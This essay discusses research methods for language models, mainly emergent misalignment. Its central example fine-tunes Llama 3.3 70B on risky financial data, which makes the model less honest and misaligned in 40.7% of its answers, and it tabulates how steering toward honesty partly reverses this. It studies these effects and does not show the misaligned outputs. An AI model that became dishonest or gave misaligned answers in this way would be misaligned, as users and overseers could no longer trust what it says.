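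Researchers can copy a language model, train one copy, leave the other alone and ask both the same questions. The difference between the copies is the effect of that training run on that model, and estimating it doesn't require the model to resemble people or other models. Psychologists can't make this comparison because nobody can observe a patient both with and without therapy. Sühr and colleagues count such interventions on models among the advantages that machine-learning researchers have over psychologists.

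The most relevant experiments use fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can lead to misbehavior on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment.

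The same paper describes an experiment on honesty. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, then measured how often its open-ended answers were misaligned and how honest it was on a separate test called MASK. They also tried to reverse the damage by steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it produces text. They took a direction associated with honesty from the original model's activity and used it in two ways to push the fine-tuned model towards honesty.

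| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty on MASK | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial data | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned, steered by method StTP | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, steered by method StMP | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

Bad traits clustered to some extent in the model. Training it on financial data made it less honest on a test unrelated to finance, and steering it towards honesty roughly halved its misaligned answers. Someone who knew how traits cluster in people could have predicted the direction of both effects.

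But the same person would have been misled by comparing the steered versions with the original. Both steered versions are more honest than the original, yet more than a fifth of their answers are misaligned, while none of the original's were. Honesty and good behavior moved together under each intervention but not across the four versions, much as typing speed and accuracy can be related differently within one person and between people.

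The experiment also does not isolate a single trait. Fine-tuning on risky financial data may change a model's tone, caution, interpretation of requests and tendency to cause harm. Steering along a direction associated with honesty may change other behavior directly rather than by changing the model's honesty. Researchers also need to compare the model with a copy trained on sound advice, to separate the effect of the bad advice from that of fine-tuning in general.

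The side effects also vary within one model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. They could use the model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. A survey of people can't supply this information about the system itself.

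Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broad harm. They found no strong case in which it did. This suggests the harm didn't depend on one particular schedule, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary if researchers repeated the same training with different random choices.

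Variation between training runs matters to a developer who wants to predict her next run. Suppose 40.7% of a model's 1,000 independent test answers are misaligned. The standard error is only 1.6 percentage points. But if results varied across runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, the next run could easily produce 30% or 50%. Asking the first model more questions would not narrow that range.

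Predicting the effect on a different model again means inferring from some AI systems to another. A count of the models that became less honest would be useful evidence, as a similar count is for people, but much less useful if all the models were variants of one original.
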